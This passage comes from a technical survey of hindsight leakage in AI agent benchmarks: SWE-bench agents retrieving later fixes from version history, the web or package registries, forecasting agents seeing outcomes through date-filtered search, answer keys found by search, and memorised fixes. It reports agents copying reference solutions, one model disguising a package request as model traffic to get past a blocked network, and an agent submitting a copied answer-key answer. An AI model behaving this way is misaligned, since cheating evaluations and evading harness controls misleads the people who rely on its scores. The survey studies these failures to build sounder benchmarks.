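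Zheng and colleagues made a similar comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, using eight models in one harness. No model scored higher with the later commits removed. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Each model ran only once on each version of the benchmark, so chance may account for part of these differences.

Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's study and almost seven in Amazon's, although Cursor also blocked web access. Different instructions may explain this. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models worked better with a target such as 50 or more tool calls, and an agent with such a target may explore the history more. They also explicitly told four Qwen models to consult the history before editing. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8%, compared with 51.4% under the usual instructions and 49.7% without the later commits.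 Jain found more attempts to retrieve fixes when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Poolside added a rule against copying solutions and saw fewer attempts, though some remained.

A drop therefore applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and environment. This also limits Jain's conclusion that newer models retrieve answers far more often than older ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a corrected version of the benchmark, left the network open for Opus 5, a later model than Opus 4.8. Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the project it was repairing in 25.

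Agents can also find fixes in private code. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) describes an audit by Superconductor, which builds benchmarks from its customers' code. In 339 runs on Superconductor's own code, 49 agents retrieved the real solution; 32 reused it directly and 17 relied on it without copying it. After Superconductor closed the leak and reran the affected cases, the top-ranked agent, which used Grok 4.5, fell to eighth place.

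### What the drop measures

An agent may retrieve a fix for a task it could have solved without it. In Cursor's study, runs that retrieved the fix made up 63% of the 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but sealing the harness lowered the score by only 14 points. If the whole drop came from those runs, the model could solve about three quarters of those tasks without the fix. Dan and colleagues report a similar proportion for an unnamed frontier model, which copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them (68%).

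Some of the other 114 may have failed by chance, so it helps to count changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues cite another repair of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes.

Blocking web access also removes legitimate help that an agent may need, such as the manual for an unfamiliar library or a screenshot linked in the bug report. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes evaluations without web access and acknowledges that agents may therefore miss part of a report. Cursor's sealed harness also removed the earlier history. The 14.1 points therefore combine the effects of losing the known fix and losing legitimate help, which Cursor did not measure separately.

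The drop may also understate leakage because the sealed score could still include some help from later fixes. Cursor left approved package registries open, and a registry may offer a newer release of the project the agent is repairing. OpenAI's o3 obtained the corrected function this way in the case described in the first section.

Faulty tasks also affect how to interpret a drop in an agent's score when it loses access to the official fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. One common fault is a test that requires details the task never mentions. Dan and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions reported "Sample.app".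 An agent that reads the official fix can see that it must remove ".app". If it fails without that access, the drop in its score is a real effect of leakage, but does not show that the agent is bad at repairing bugs.

### Replacing the fix instead of closing the web

The two-run test distinguishes the effect of leakage from the effect of losing tools, because it changes only the later fix and leaves every tool in place. If the agent's submissions follow the substituted fix more often than chance would explain, a missing manual cannot be the cause, since the manual is available in both copies.

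This comparison proves a leak, but it is a poor way to measure how many points the leak is worth. If the substituted fix fails the hidden tests, an agent that copies it will fail some tasks that it could have solved alone, and the evaluator will overestimate the benefit of the real fix. To measure the benefit, the evaluator can replace the fix with a harmless, irrelevant change, such as a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. Suppose the results are:

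| Version | Legitimate tools | Later fix | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Available | The real one | 80% |
| Substituted | Available | An irrelevant change | 68% |
| Sealed | Removed | None | 60% |

An evaluator comparing only the open and sealed versions would see a drop of 20 points. The substituted version shows that the fix accounts for 12 of them and the tools for 8. An agent that finds no fix may spend longer searching for one, so some of the 12 points may be due to wasted effort.

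Substitution is fairly simple for the local history, since the evaluator can rebuild the later commits with different contents. The web takes more work, because the evaluator has to intercept requests for the project's pages and return edited copies. Archives, mirrors and package registries need the same treatment, or have to be blocked in every version. None of the studies above did this for the web, so we don't know how much of Cursor's 14.1 points came from leakage. The comparison by Gupta and colleagues largely isolates the effect of leakage from later commits, because their agents lost no legitimate tools.

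### Borderline cases

With a decision time of 1 March 2019, the sample map from the previous section allows the agent to use code, packages and web pages from up to that date. The test depends on the date of the contents, regardless of whether the agent's behaviour looks like cheating.

The agent may read documentation that is old enough, such as a manual from February 2019, but today's manual for the same project may describe how the program behaves after the repair. If the bug report says only that a function crashes on an empty file, and today's manual says that the function returns an empty list, the agent learns, without seeing any code from the fix, what the hidden tests probably require.

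Installing a package is normally harmless, but installers usually choose the newest version. An agent that installs today's release of the project it is repairing also downloads the fix, even if it only wanted a working copy. It violates the non-anticipativity constraint if it then opens the corrected file, or runs the new release to see the correct output, and acts on the result. The map's local collection of packages prevents this without banning installation.

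The same rule can also permit behavior that looks like cheating. Poolside lists a run in which an agent tried to download a released version of astropy, a Python package for astronomy, to see how a function looked before recent changes. Poolside treats this as a search for the reference solution. But if that version came out before decision time, the map allows the download, and a careful programmer might well have done the same.

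Cursor's study contains a subtler case. The task came from a 2019 bug report about jq, a program for processing structured data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed it, which pushed it towards searching for the fix.

The installed program did not expose its source code, but it showed that a repair existed. An agent could also have run it on any input and copied the correct output. If the repair had not yet happened, the agent would have seen the bug and might have started to investigate it. Under the sample map, the search for the fix would then be a violation even if it found nothing, because the decision to search depended on a later event. One trajectory cannot establish this dependence, since the agent might have searched anyway. An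 evaluator could test for it by installing a copy of jq with the bug in one environment and a repaired copy in another, then comparing how often the agent searches for a fix.

A program version newer than the bug report can also lower the score. An agent that cannot reproduce the bug may conclude that the report is mistaken and change nothing. Installing the version from the time of the report solves this problem, so it helps honest agents as well.

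Rules based on the type of action get such cases wrong. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* describes a check that fails any successful run in which the agent used certain functions for inspecting the history, whatever the date of the commits it read. All 339 agents in Superconductor's audit used version control, most often to list past commits, but only 49 retrieved the solution. A check on the action alone would have failed many honest runs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a better criterion because it defines mining repository history as using local records to reconstruct a future fix. But its warning signs include ordinary searches of the history, so a reviewer also has to check what the agent found.

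### Real tools, but no fixes from the future

Many developers of coding agents object to blocking web access in benchmarks, because real programmers search the web every day. Poolside considers web search an essential ability and does not want a benchmark that differs too much from normal use. *BeyondSWE* (2026) includes tasks that require knowledge from outside the project and uses an agent with search to study when searching helps. An agent that cannot find and understand a library's manual would be of little use in practice, and an offline benchmark would not reveal this weakness.

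The opposing argument is that a developer facing a new bug has no corrected file to download, because nobody has written the fix yet. A score that depends on downloading one therefore overstates how well the agent would handle a new bug, even if the search looks natural.

The two arguments do not conflict, because one concerns the tools programmers use and the other concerns whether the fix exists yet. A benchmark can give the agent a search engine, a version history and a package installer, all with contents from before decision time. *SWE-Time* (2026) does this for version histories. It gives the agent a report of a fault that an earlier change introduced, together with the real history up to a cutoff chosen for that case. Agents may inspect, build and test old versions, while later evidence stays in a separate environment.

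Without a dated copy of the web, a benchmark builder has to either accept leaks or remove some of the agent's tools. Dan and colleagues removed tools by letting the agent connect only to the model during a run. This is stricter than CAIS's list of blocked GitHub addresses, which leaves the rest of the web open. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, and the harness refused it. Opus 5 still solved 99.4% of the corrected tasks under these conditions, though the restriction cannot stop a model from using a fix it remembers from training.

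Jain prefers private code because agents can then use the web freely without finding the answer there. But private code is not enough by itself. Superconductor's code was private, yet its audit found that 12 of the 49 agents that retrieved a solution did so through the company's own access to GitHub. The company now removes later commits and blocks GitHub, but keeps the earlier history so that agents can work normally.

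A benchmark builder can also set decision time to the day of the run. People who use an old version of a program often encounter bugs that its maintainers have since fixed, and it is sensible for them to look for the existing fix. If the benchmark declares that published fixes are allowed, retrieving one is not a leak. The score then measures how well an agent solves a known problem by any available means, and the builder should not present it as evidence that the agent can fix a new bug.

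## Search and retrieval under a date limit

Some builders of coding benchmarks prevent leaks by taking the agent offline. This is less practical for forecasting, where agents need recent evidence. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports that search improved the Brier scores of all eight models tested on its benchmark, FABench. Many builders therefore let the agent search today's web but ask the search engine to return only pages dated before decision time.

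### Today's web with a date filter

*ForecastGym* shows in symbols why this does not recreate the web of the past. Let t be decision time and T the later day on which the benchmark runs. W(t) is what the web contained at t, and S(Q, W) is what a search engine returns for the queries Q on the web W. The agent could receive either of two sets of results:

**Searched later and filtered: all pages d in S(Q, W(T)) with date(d) ≤ t**

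**Captured at the time: S(Q, W(t))**

Suppose an agent must forecast, as of 1 June, who will win a football match on 5 June, and the benchmark runs in December. A search filter checks the date on a page, which may differ from the day its current text became public.

| Page | Date on the page | Was this text public on 1 June? | Does the filter keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preview of the match that the website later turned into a report of the result | 28 May | No | Yes |
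| A preview from 30 May, labelled with the date of the match | 5 June | Yes | No |
| A history of the club from 2015 | None | Yes | No |

The first page gives the agent the result, and the agent loses the other two, which are legitimate evidence. Missing and wrong dates are both common. Only 36.8% of the documents that *ForecastGym* collected had a date, and 6.7% of those had a date later than the day of collection. Most of these were previews and statistics pages that used the date of an upcoming match. A page that someone has since deleted is missing from W(T), so no filter can recover it.

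### How much later information gets through

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib and colleagues measured how often date-filtered search results leak. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions.

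OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then received each page together with the question and its answer. It rated the page on a scale from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (the page reveals the answer), where 3 means a major clue.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

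The last two rows depend on the number of pages collected, so an agent that opens only five pages will find a revealing one less often. The ratings seem fairly reliable. On a sample of 134 pages, the model's ratings matched those of human annotators 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same rating, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

Older questions leak more, probably because their pages have had longer to change. On Google, over 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 26.6% for questions from 2025.

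El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on scores by having the same model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after its training data ended. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as the 0.244 it got with no pages. With only the pages rated 3 or 4, the average was 0.108. The median score fell from 0.102 to 0.014, so on half of the questions the model's probability was within about 12 percentage points of the outcome.

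This is a poor estimate of how much leakage inflates a whole benchmark's score, because the researchers chose these 93 questions for having at least one page that revealed the answer. They also gave the forecaster only the leaking pages, about five per question, whereas an agent would have to find them among dozens of clean ones. Finally, the same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so any misreading of a page could have affected both.

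### How pages get past the filter

Date-limited search can leak later information, most simply because pages change after they are published. One question from November 2021 was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile-test database that first appeared in 2017, but its editors had since added launches up to 2023.

Material around an article can change too. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but the page's list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023.

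Some pages give a false date. One was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. This answered a question from 2021 about whether NATO would gain a member before 2024, and rechecking the date on the page would not have caught the leak.

### Absence as a signal

A page can also leak the answer by omission. One question from October 2021 was whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the two countries' conflict, covering 1951 to 2025, that mentioned no war. A reader can infer the answer from the timeline, although no sentence on the page states it.

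How much a reader can infer from an omission depends on how complete the page is. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% probability of a war, then reads a detailed timeline that would have had a 95% chance of mentioning a war if there had been one. If the timeline mentions no war, the probability falls to (0.1 × 0.05)/(0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%. If the source is instead a short article that had only a 20% chance of mentioning a war, the probability falls only to (0.1 × 0.8)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%. El Lahib and colleagues therefore count an omission only in a clearly comprehensive source, and never rate it above 3.

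A page that omits an event reveals something about the future only if it covers the time after t. A timeline that ends in October 2021 doesn't mention a war in 2022 whether or not there was one. Reviewers who look only for statements about later events can miss this kind of leak, so they should also check how far the page's coverage extends. In a two-run test, the evaluator has to add an invented war to one copy of the timeline, because the original has no entry to alter.

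### Results captured before the outcome

*ForecastGym* avoids date filters by searching while the questions are still open. Its first batch of questions opened on 14 September 2026, and collection ran for two weeks. In each round, a language model wrote up to four queries per question, covering the rule that would settle the question, the latest news, how often similar events happen, and reasons the likely outcome might not occur. All four search services received the same queries, plus up to two follow-ups if their results left a gap.

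The system stored each result with its source, query and retrieval time. If it missed a collection, it recorded the gap instead of searching again later. The 14,377 requests cost about $130. Agents later read the stored results in order and could not search. The replay hid any result that showed the question's market price, since a model could copy the price.

To test whether searching later would have worked just as well, the researchers repeated two of the original queries for each of 60 settled questions. They ran each query once without a filter and once with the service's own filter for pages published before t. A language model that knew the outcomes judged which results contained information from after t, and whether that information came close to stating the outcome. Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from the filtered results.

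| Search service | Outcome revealed, no filter | Outcome revealed, date filter | Leaking results, date filter | Brier score, date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 27% | 0.080 |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 18% | 0.137 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 17% | 0.194 |
| Parallel | 90% | No suitable filter | – | – |

The filters failed in different ways. Exa removed the results it dated after t but kept those without a date, which made up 61% of its results. Serper, which returns Google's results, still included some dated after t (12%). Tavily attaches no dates to its results, so nobody can check what its filter does. Parallel's filter can only select pages published after a given date, but a replay needs pages published before it.

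The judge also flagged 10% of the questions based on the search results that *ForecastGym* had captured from Tavily at the time. Most of these flags were either for outcomes that were already public, such as a review score that had already passed the question's threshold, or false alarms, such as an article about an earlier game. The other percentages may therefore be somewhat too high, but false alarms on this scale can't explain figures of 43% to 92%.

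Gemini's Brier score was 0.224 with the captured results. It scored significantly better with filtered results from Exa and Tavily, in both cases beating the prediction market's 0.176 on the full set of settled questions. Its score with filtered results from Serper was not significantly different from its score with the captured results. The captured results in this comparison all came from Tavily, so the scores for Exa and Serper also reflect a change of search service.

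A capture contains only the answers to queries sent at the time. *ForecastGym* examined 111 cases in which the models did much worse than the market, and found that the most common cause was a public fact missing from the evidence. Usually another service had returned the fact, or no query had looked for it. An agent that could search freely might have found some of these facts, but testing a new way of searching requires a new collection.

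### Ranking with hindsight

A benchmark builder can instead save a fixed set of web pages and let the agent search them. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) stored tens of thousands of pages for each question so that new models could research the same questions under the same conditions. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and an average of about 10,100 stored pages per question. FutureSearch, the company behind the series, has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions.

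The order in which these pages appear in search results can change even though their text is fixed. According to *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, RetroSearch, the search tool in the first two editions, sends the agent's query to live Google search and drops all results that are not among the stored pages. In *ForecastGym*'s notation, this replaces W(T) with W(t), but S is still today's search engine. The developers acknowledge that the ranking may leak later information.

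The order of search results can reveal later events even when every page in them was written before the date limit. Suppose a prime minister has to choose between two candidates for a post, and the stored pages from May include one profile of each. In June, the prime minister appoints the second candidate. Many people then link to her profile, and Google moves it from page three to the top. An agent that searches in July for likely candidates sees her May profile first because she was appointed in June.

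Paleka and colleagues give two examples that probably have this cause. They searched Google for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, although few people connected that date with US politics before the 2021 attack on the Capitol. The results of a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

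It is unclear how much ranking has affected scores on *Bench to the Future*. Wildman and colleagues report results comparable to those of forecasters who used the internet while questions were still open, which suggests that the effect is not very large. Liptay and colleagues found that offline agents were more accurate than agents with the live web. They count this in favour of their method, but a leak through the ranking would also make offline agents more accurate. The choice of model may also explain the difference, because the best offline agent used Claude Opus 4.6 (Brier score 0.131), while the best forecast from the original live research used Gemini 3.0 Pro (0.138).

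To investigate the leak, an evaluator could record a search engine's ranking at t and compare it with the ranking of the same pages after the outcome. The evaluator could then give the agent the pages in both orders and compare its forecasts over repeated runs. Reordering the pages arbitrarily would show only that the agent is sensitive to order, not that later events affect the order it normally sees.

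The leak disappears if the search tool uses nothing from after t. FABench ranks its stored pages with BM25, a formula that scores a page higher the more often it contains the query's words, especially words that are rare in the collection. FABench calculates rarity from pages captured before t. An obscure official's name might be rare in May and common by July, after a scandal. If the formula ranked May's pages using July's figures, the name would count for less and the order of the pages would change.

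The same query to this archive also returns the same results in every run, which Google does not guarantee. But a simple formula may find less than a modern search engine. Paleka and colleagues also suggest using older language models to match queries with pages, but expect this could make retrieval much worse.

### Screening the results

A second language model can read each search result, instead of relying on its date, and remove those with information from after the cutoff date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) combines such a reviewer with a date filter. The reviewer sees the result and the cutoff date, but not the question or the answer. It must remove anything that mentions an event after the cutoff, even if the event was only scheduled or predicted, as well as any doubtful cases.

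GPT-6.1 Sol checked a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter and flagged 137 (1.37%) as containing facts from after the cutoff. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the unflagged results. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a leak rate of 0.3% among the unflagged results, so the true overall rate could be about 1.7%.

The 1.37% leak rate is per result, and a forecast uses several results. An agent in *OracleProto* can make four searches with five results each, and the filter keeps roughly 40% of those 20 results, or eight. If leaks were independent, about 10% of forecasts would include at least one (1 − 0.9863^8 ≈ 0.10). Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower this figure, and many may not reveal the answer.

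Ma and colleagues also tested four models on 300 questions with different levels of protection. GLM-5 scored 45 out of 100 without search, 56 with both the date filter and the reviewer, and 72 with the date filter alone. Across the four models, leaving out the reviewer raised the score by 12.7 to 16.4 points, more than the 11.0 points between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in their main experiment. Leakage accounts for only part of the increase, because the reviewer also removed legitimate evidence, such as schedules and forecasts published before the cutoff.

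The date limit can also fail when the reviewer misjudges a date or the benchmark records an answer date that is too late. For a question about the 2026 Hugo Awards, the reviewer removed a page dated September 2025 because it wrongly judged that date to be later than April 2026. For a question about the top three drivers in the Monaco Grand Prix, the benchmark recorded 8 June 2026 as the date of the answer, but the result was already public on 7 June. The reviewer correctly kept a race report from 7 June, the last permitted day, and GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and named all three drivers.

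FABench's reviewer has a less strict rule. It allows plans and predictions that appeared before t, but it withholds a page if it can't establish when the text became public. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages, while *OracleProto*'s reviewer removed well over half of the results. The benchmarks use different questions and search tools, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Repeating 3,087 of FABench's reviews with more reasoning effort revealed later information in only 14 pages that had originally passed.

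Removing pages can itself introduce hindsight. Suppose two actors with online biographies are favourites for a prize. After the ceremony, someone adds the prize to the winner's biography. The reviewer withholds that page and lets the loser's through, so an agent that finds only one of them can guess who won. The reviewer never saw the question, but its decision depended on what happened after t. Replacing the page with its last version from before t avoids the problem. FABench does this for Wikipedia articles, which have a complete edit history.

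Paleka and colleagues describe another way filters can raise scores. A newspaper may predict in May that a minister will stay in office, then update the same page when she resigns in June. A filter that removes the updated page also removes a misleading prediction that forecasters in May would have read, so the agent has an easier task than they did.

The bias can be stronger if the reviewer knows the answer. According to FABench, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine* withheld a forecast of award nominations because it matched the outcome, even though it was published two days before the announcement. A filter that removes correct predictions and keeps wrong ones makes the evidence misleading, so the benchmark may underestimate how well an agent can forecast.

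### Answer keys found by search

Search can also undermine benchmarks that don't involve forecasting. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on general knowledge and reasoning questions. They checked whether the agents had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

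| Benchmark | Questions for which an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| GPQA | 1.9–4.2% |
| SimpleQA | 1.0–1.2% |

In one case, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the benchmark, and submitted the copy's answer. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the copies raised the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. That difference still matters when comparing leading models, whose scores can be close.

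The check examined only web addresses, so it missed copies on other websites or under unusual names. It could also produce false alarms. For Humanity's Last Exam, it searched Hugging Face addresses for "hle", which also occurs in "athlete". Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools could not read its dataset previews.

A date limit can help even on benchmarks whose correct answers never change. An answer key cannot appear on the web before someone writes the benchmark, so a builder can exclude everything published since the benchmark's release. With such a limit, Perplexity's agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with unrestricted search, but still much higher than without search. Some of the lost points may have come from copied answers and some from useful newer pages. The filter relied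 on page metadata, so it may have let some later pages through.

Other safeguards are easy to get around. Many benchmarks include a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps AI developers exclude the benchmark from training data, but Han and colleagues found that people who uploaded copies had sometimes removed it. Restricting access to the original does not help once someone has published a copy. Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters and searching the retrieved text for the exact wording of the questions. To show that an agent copies answers, an evaluator can replace the answer key with a wrong one, as in the multiplication example.

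### Live questions, frozen pages and captured results

The safest way to rule out leaks is to ask about events that have not happened yet, because no page can contain the outcome. But researchers have to wait for the answers, often for weeks or months. They also cannot repeat the test under the same conditions, because the web changes and the outcomes become known. The other designs avoid the wait but give weaker guarantees or restrict the agent.

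| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Live questions | Nothing the agent finds can reveal the outcome | A wait for every score, and new questions for every round |
| Captured results | Both the pages and their order date from decision time | Agents cannot write their own queries, and collection must start before the outcome |
| Frozen pages | The text dates from decision time, but the order does so only with a dated search tool | Storage of thousands of pages per question, and no access to anything else |
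| Screened live web | No firm guarantee, only a low rate of leaks if the reviewer is good | A review of every page, and the loss of legitimate evidence |

The last three also require a model whose training data end before decision time. Liptay and colleagues note that their questions cover only October to December 2025, so newer models need new questions. A builder who has to crawl pages for each question while it is open, as they did, therefore has to plan every edition in advance.

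A general archive is more flexible. FABench uses Common Crawl's collection of news pages, which grows whether or not anyone is building a benchmark, so its builders can choose a past date and write questions for it afterwards. They then have to keep hindsight out of the questions as well, and they acknowledge writing some questions in the first release with the outcomes visible. *FutureSim* (2026) releases an archive of about 7.4 million news articles to the agent day by day over 88 simulated days. Agents can use ordinary file tools on the articles released so far, but have no web access.

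The best choice depends on what the score should measure. Captured results work for comparing how well models reason, because every model reads the same evidence. They can't measure how well an agent searches, which requires frozen pages and a search tool that uses no later information. A screened web search can add sources that the archive lacks, and running the benchmark with and without it shows how much the result depends on the reviewer. FABench supports both versions.

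## Knowledge stored in the model's weights

A model's weights can contain information about the outcome of a replayed event even if the agent has no web access and its disk contains nothing from after decision time. For example, training data that run to January 2026 may include discussion of a bug that programmers fixed in 2019, along with the release notes, tutorials and later code that mention the fix.

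### Training as an earlier move

In product form, the developer who trains the model is another decision maker, whose action is the set of weights. The benchmark assumes these weights depend only on the past. But the developer trains the model on text written after the fix, so the developer's actual field contains the fix. The weights can therefore depend on whether the project adopted fix A or fix B, and the agent uses them at every step.

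In the replayed history, the agent acts first, followed by the author of the fix and then the developer, but in the run the agent acts last. The leak enters during training, much as hindsight enters a question when its author already knows the answer. If the weights contain no usable trace of the fix, for example because the project is obscure, the agent acts the same way whichever fix the project adopted, and there is no leak.

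The two-run test can't detect this kind of leak, because altering the files and web pages doesn't change the weights. An agent that remembers fix A will submit it in both copies and pass. To change the weights too, the evaluator would need to train a second model on data in which the project adopted fix B. Outside evaluators lack the training data and the money for this, and Zhang and Stadie point out that nobody can untrain a released model. An older model is a poor substitute because it differs in many other ways.

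Kong and colleagues recommend an easier check for financial models, in which the tester replaces a company's name and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model still mentions facts about the original company, it has recognised the company from the remaining details. But those facts may date from before decision time, so this proves only that the model is using its memory, not hindsight.

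### Memorised fixes in SWE-bench

Two studies looked for memorised bug fixes in models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025), gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file in 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It did so for 59% of newer bug reports from three of the same projects, and for 52% of reports from two other popular projects, pandas and PyTorch. Excluding reports that mention the file, the figures were 70%, 50% and 46%.

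A model could legitimately know how a project's files were arranged before decision time, which may explain why it does worse on unfamiliar projects. The 20-point gap between older and newer reports from the same projects is harder to explain this way. However, the newer reports may be more difficult, or concern code that changed after the model's training.

Liang and colleagues also deleted functions from files and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 35.0% of the five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of one) that Claude Opus 4 wrote also occurred in the official fix. No model exceeded 18.2% on tasks outside SWE-bench. But 28.8% of Opus 4's sequences also occurred in the old, faulty function, which was public at decision time. Much of the overlap may therefore come from remembering the old code, which is allowed.

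In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026) asked Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to name the files that each fix had changed, again given only the bug report. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BeetleBox and SWE-rebench are other collections of bugs from public projects.

| Benchmark | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
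|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 73% |
| BeetleBox | 12% | 43% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% | 35% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% | 34% |

The large gaps between the two columns suggest that fixes in the other benchmarks change more files, in which case the first column exaggerates the difference. When Prathifkumar and colleagues added a list of the project's files to the prompt, the model named at least one correct file in 84% of the SWE-bench tasks and 87% of the January tasks from SWE-rebench. The model's advantage on SWE-bench therefore came from recalling file names, not from the tasks being easier in general.

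Both studies provide good evidence that the models had seen these projects often, and weaker evidence that they remembered the fixes. Neither measures how many points memory adds to a benchmark score.

### Why scores before and after the cutoff mislead

Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff is a simple way to measure the effect, but it can show a gap without any memorisation. Zhang and Stadie tested five models on questions the models could not have memorised. Relative to human forecasters, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 still did better on the older half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, showed no significant gap.

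Zhang and Stadie call the cause recency. A model trained up to December 2025 has current information about officeholders and polls in January 2026, but this information gradually goes out of date. When Zhang and Stadie gave all five models questions from the same few months of 2026, every gap shrank to 0.017 or less and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. So the size of the gap depended mainly on how long a period the questions covered.

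As their theorem shows, collecting more scores cannot solve this problem, because the scores reveal only the observed error, which is the honest error minus the leakage. The honest error is the average Brier score that the model would get using only legitimate information. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage is zero after the cutoff and never makes the average worse before it. They place no restriction on how the honest error changes over time, because recency can take many forms. Suppose a model's observed error is 0.12 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. At least three explanations fit:

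| Explanation | Honest error before the cutoff | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Recency only | 0.12 | 0 |
| Some of each | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Leakage only | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The honest error could also be higher than 0.20, since the earlier questions may have been harder. In general, if m is the observed error before the cutoff, leakage can be anything from 0 to 1 − m, or from 0 to 0.88 in this example.

The same argument applies when a model does equally well before and after its cutoff. If the observed error is 0.20 in both periods, the error before the cutoff might have been 0.28 without memorised answers. Equal performance is therefore no evidence that a benchmark is free of hindsight leakage.

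### How partial memory inflates a score

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to gain a lot from it. Suppose its honest forecast is h, the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and memory moves the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. Let w be the fraction of the distance it moves, so that w is now a number between 0 and 1, not a scenario. The new forecast is

**p = (1 − w)h + wy**

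Subtracting y gives p − y = (1 − w)(h − y). The squared error is therefore (1 − w)² times the honest squared error, and the reduction is

**Inflation = honest error × (1 − (1 − w)²) = honest error × w(2 − w)**

For w = 0.5, the factor w(2 − w) is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so a model that moves halfway gets 75% of the benefit of knowing the outcome for certain. For w = 0.3, the factor is 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, or 51%.

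For example, if a model would give an event a probability of 40% without hindsight, its squared error is 0.36 when the event happens. The forecast rises to 70% and the error falls to 0.09 with w = 0.5, compared with 58% and about 0.176 with w = 0.3.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising outcomes. If the model would have given the actual outcome a 95% chance without leakage, its error would have been only 0.0025, so perfect memory could reduce it by no more than that. An auditor who knows only what share of the questions a model has memorised can't tell how much its score is inflated, because the model might have forecast those questions well anyway.

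Zhang and Stadie derive a different formula for pass-or-fail tasks. If an agent would pass with probability p₀ without memorisation and reproduces a memorised solution with probability w, its chance of passing rises by w(1 − p₀). For example, an agent that would pass 60% of the time without memorisation and remembers the solution half of the time passes 80% of the time. This 20-point increase is half of the possible gain, so partial memory helps less here than under the Brier score.

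Both formulas assume that memory helps. A model that misremembers an outcome, or remembers an early report that later proved false, can do worse than it would have without that memory.

### Two ways to estimate leakage

An evaluator needs information beyond the scores to narrow the range. Zhang and Stadie propose two sources, a known training cutoff and a clean control model.

A model can't have memorised anything from after its training cutoff, but its knowledge of the world goes out of date gradually. If the error it would make without leakage changes smoothly over time, a sudden rise in the observed error at the cutoff must come from leakage lowering the error before that date. For example, if the error is 0.15 on questions that resolved just before the cutoff and 0.19 on those that resolved just after, the estimated leakage at that point is 0.04. Economists call this method regression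 discontinuity.

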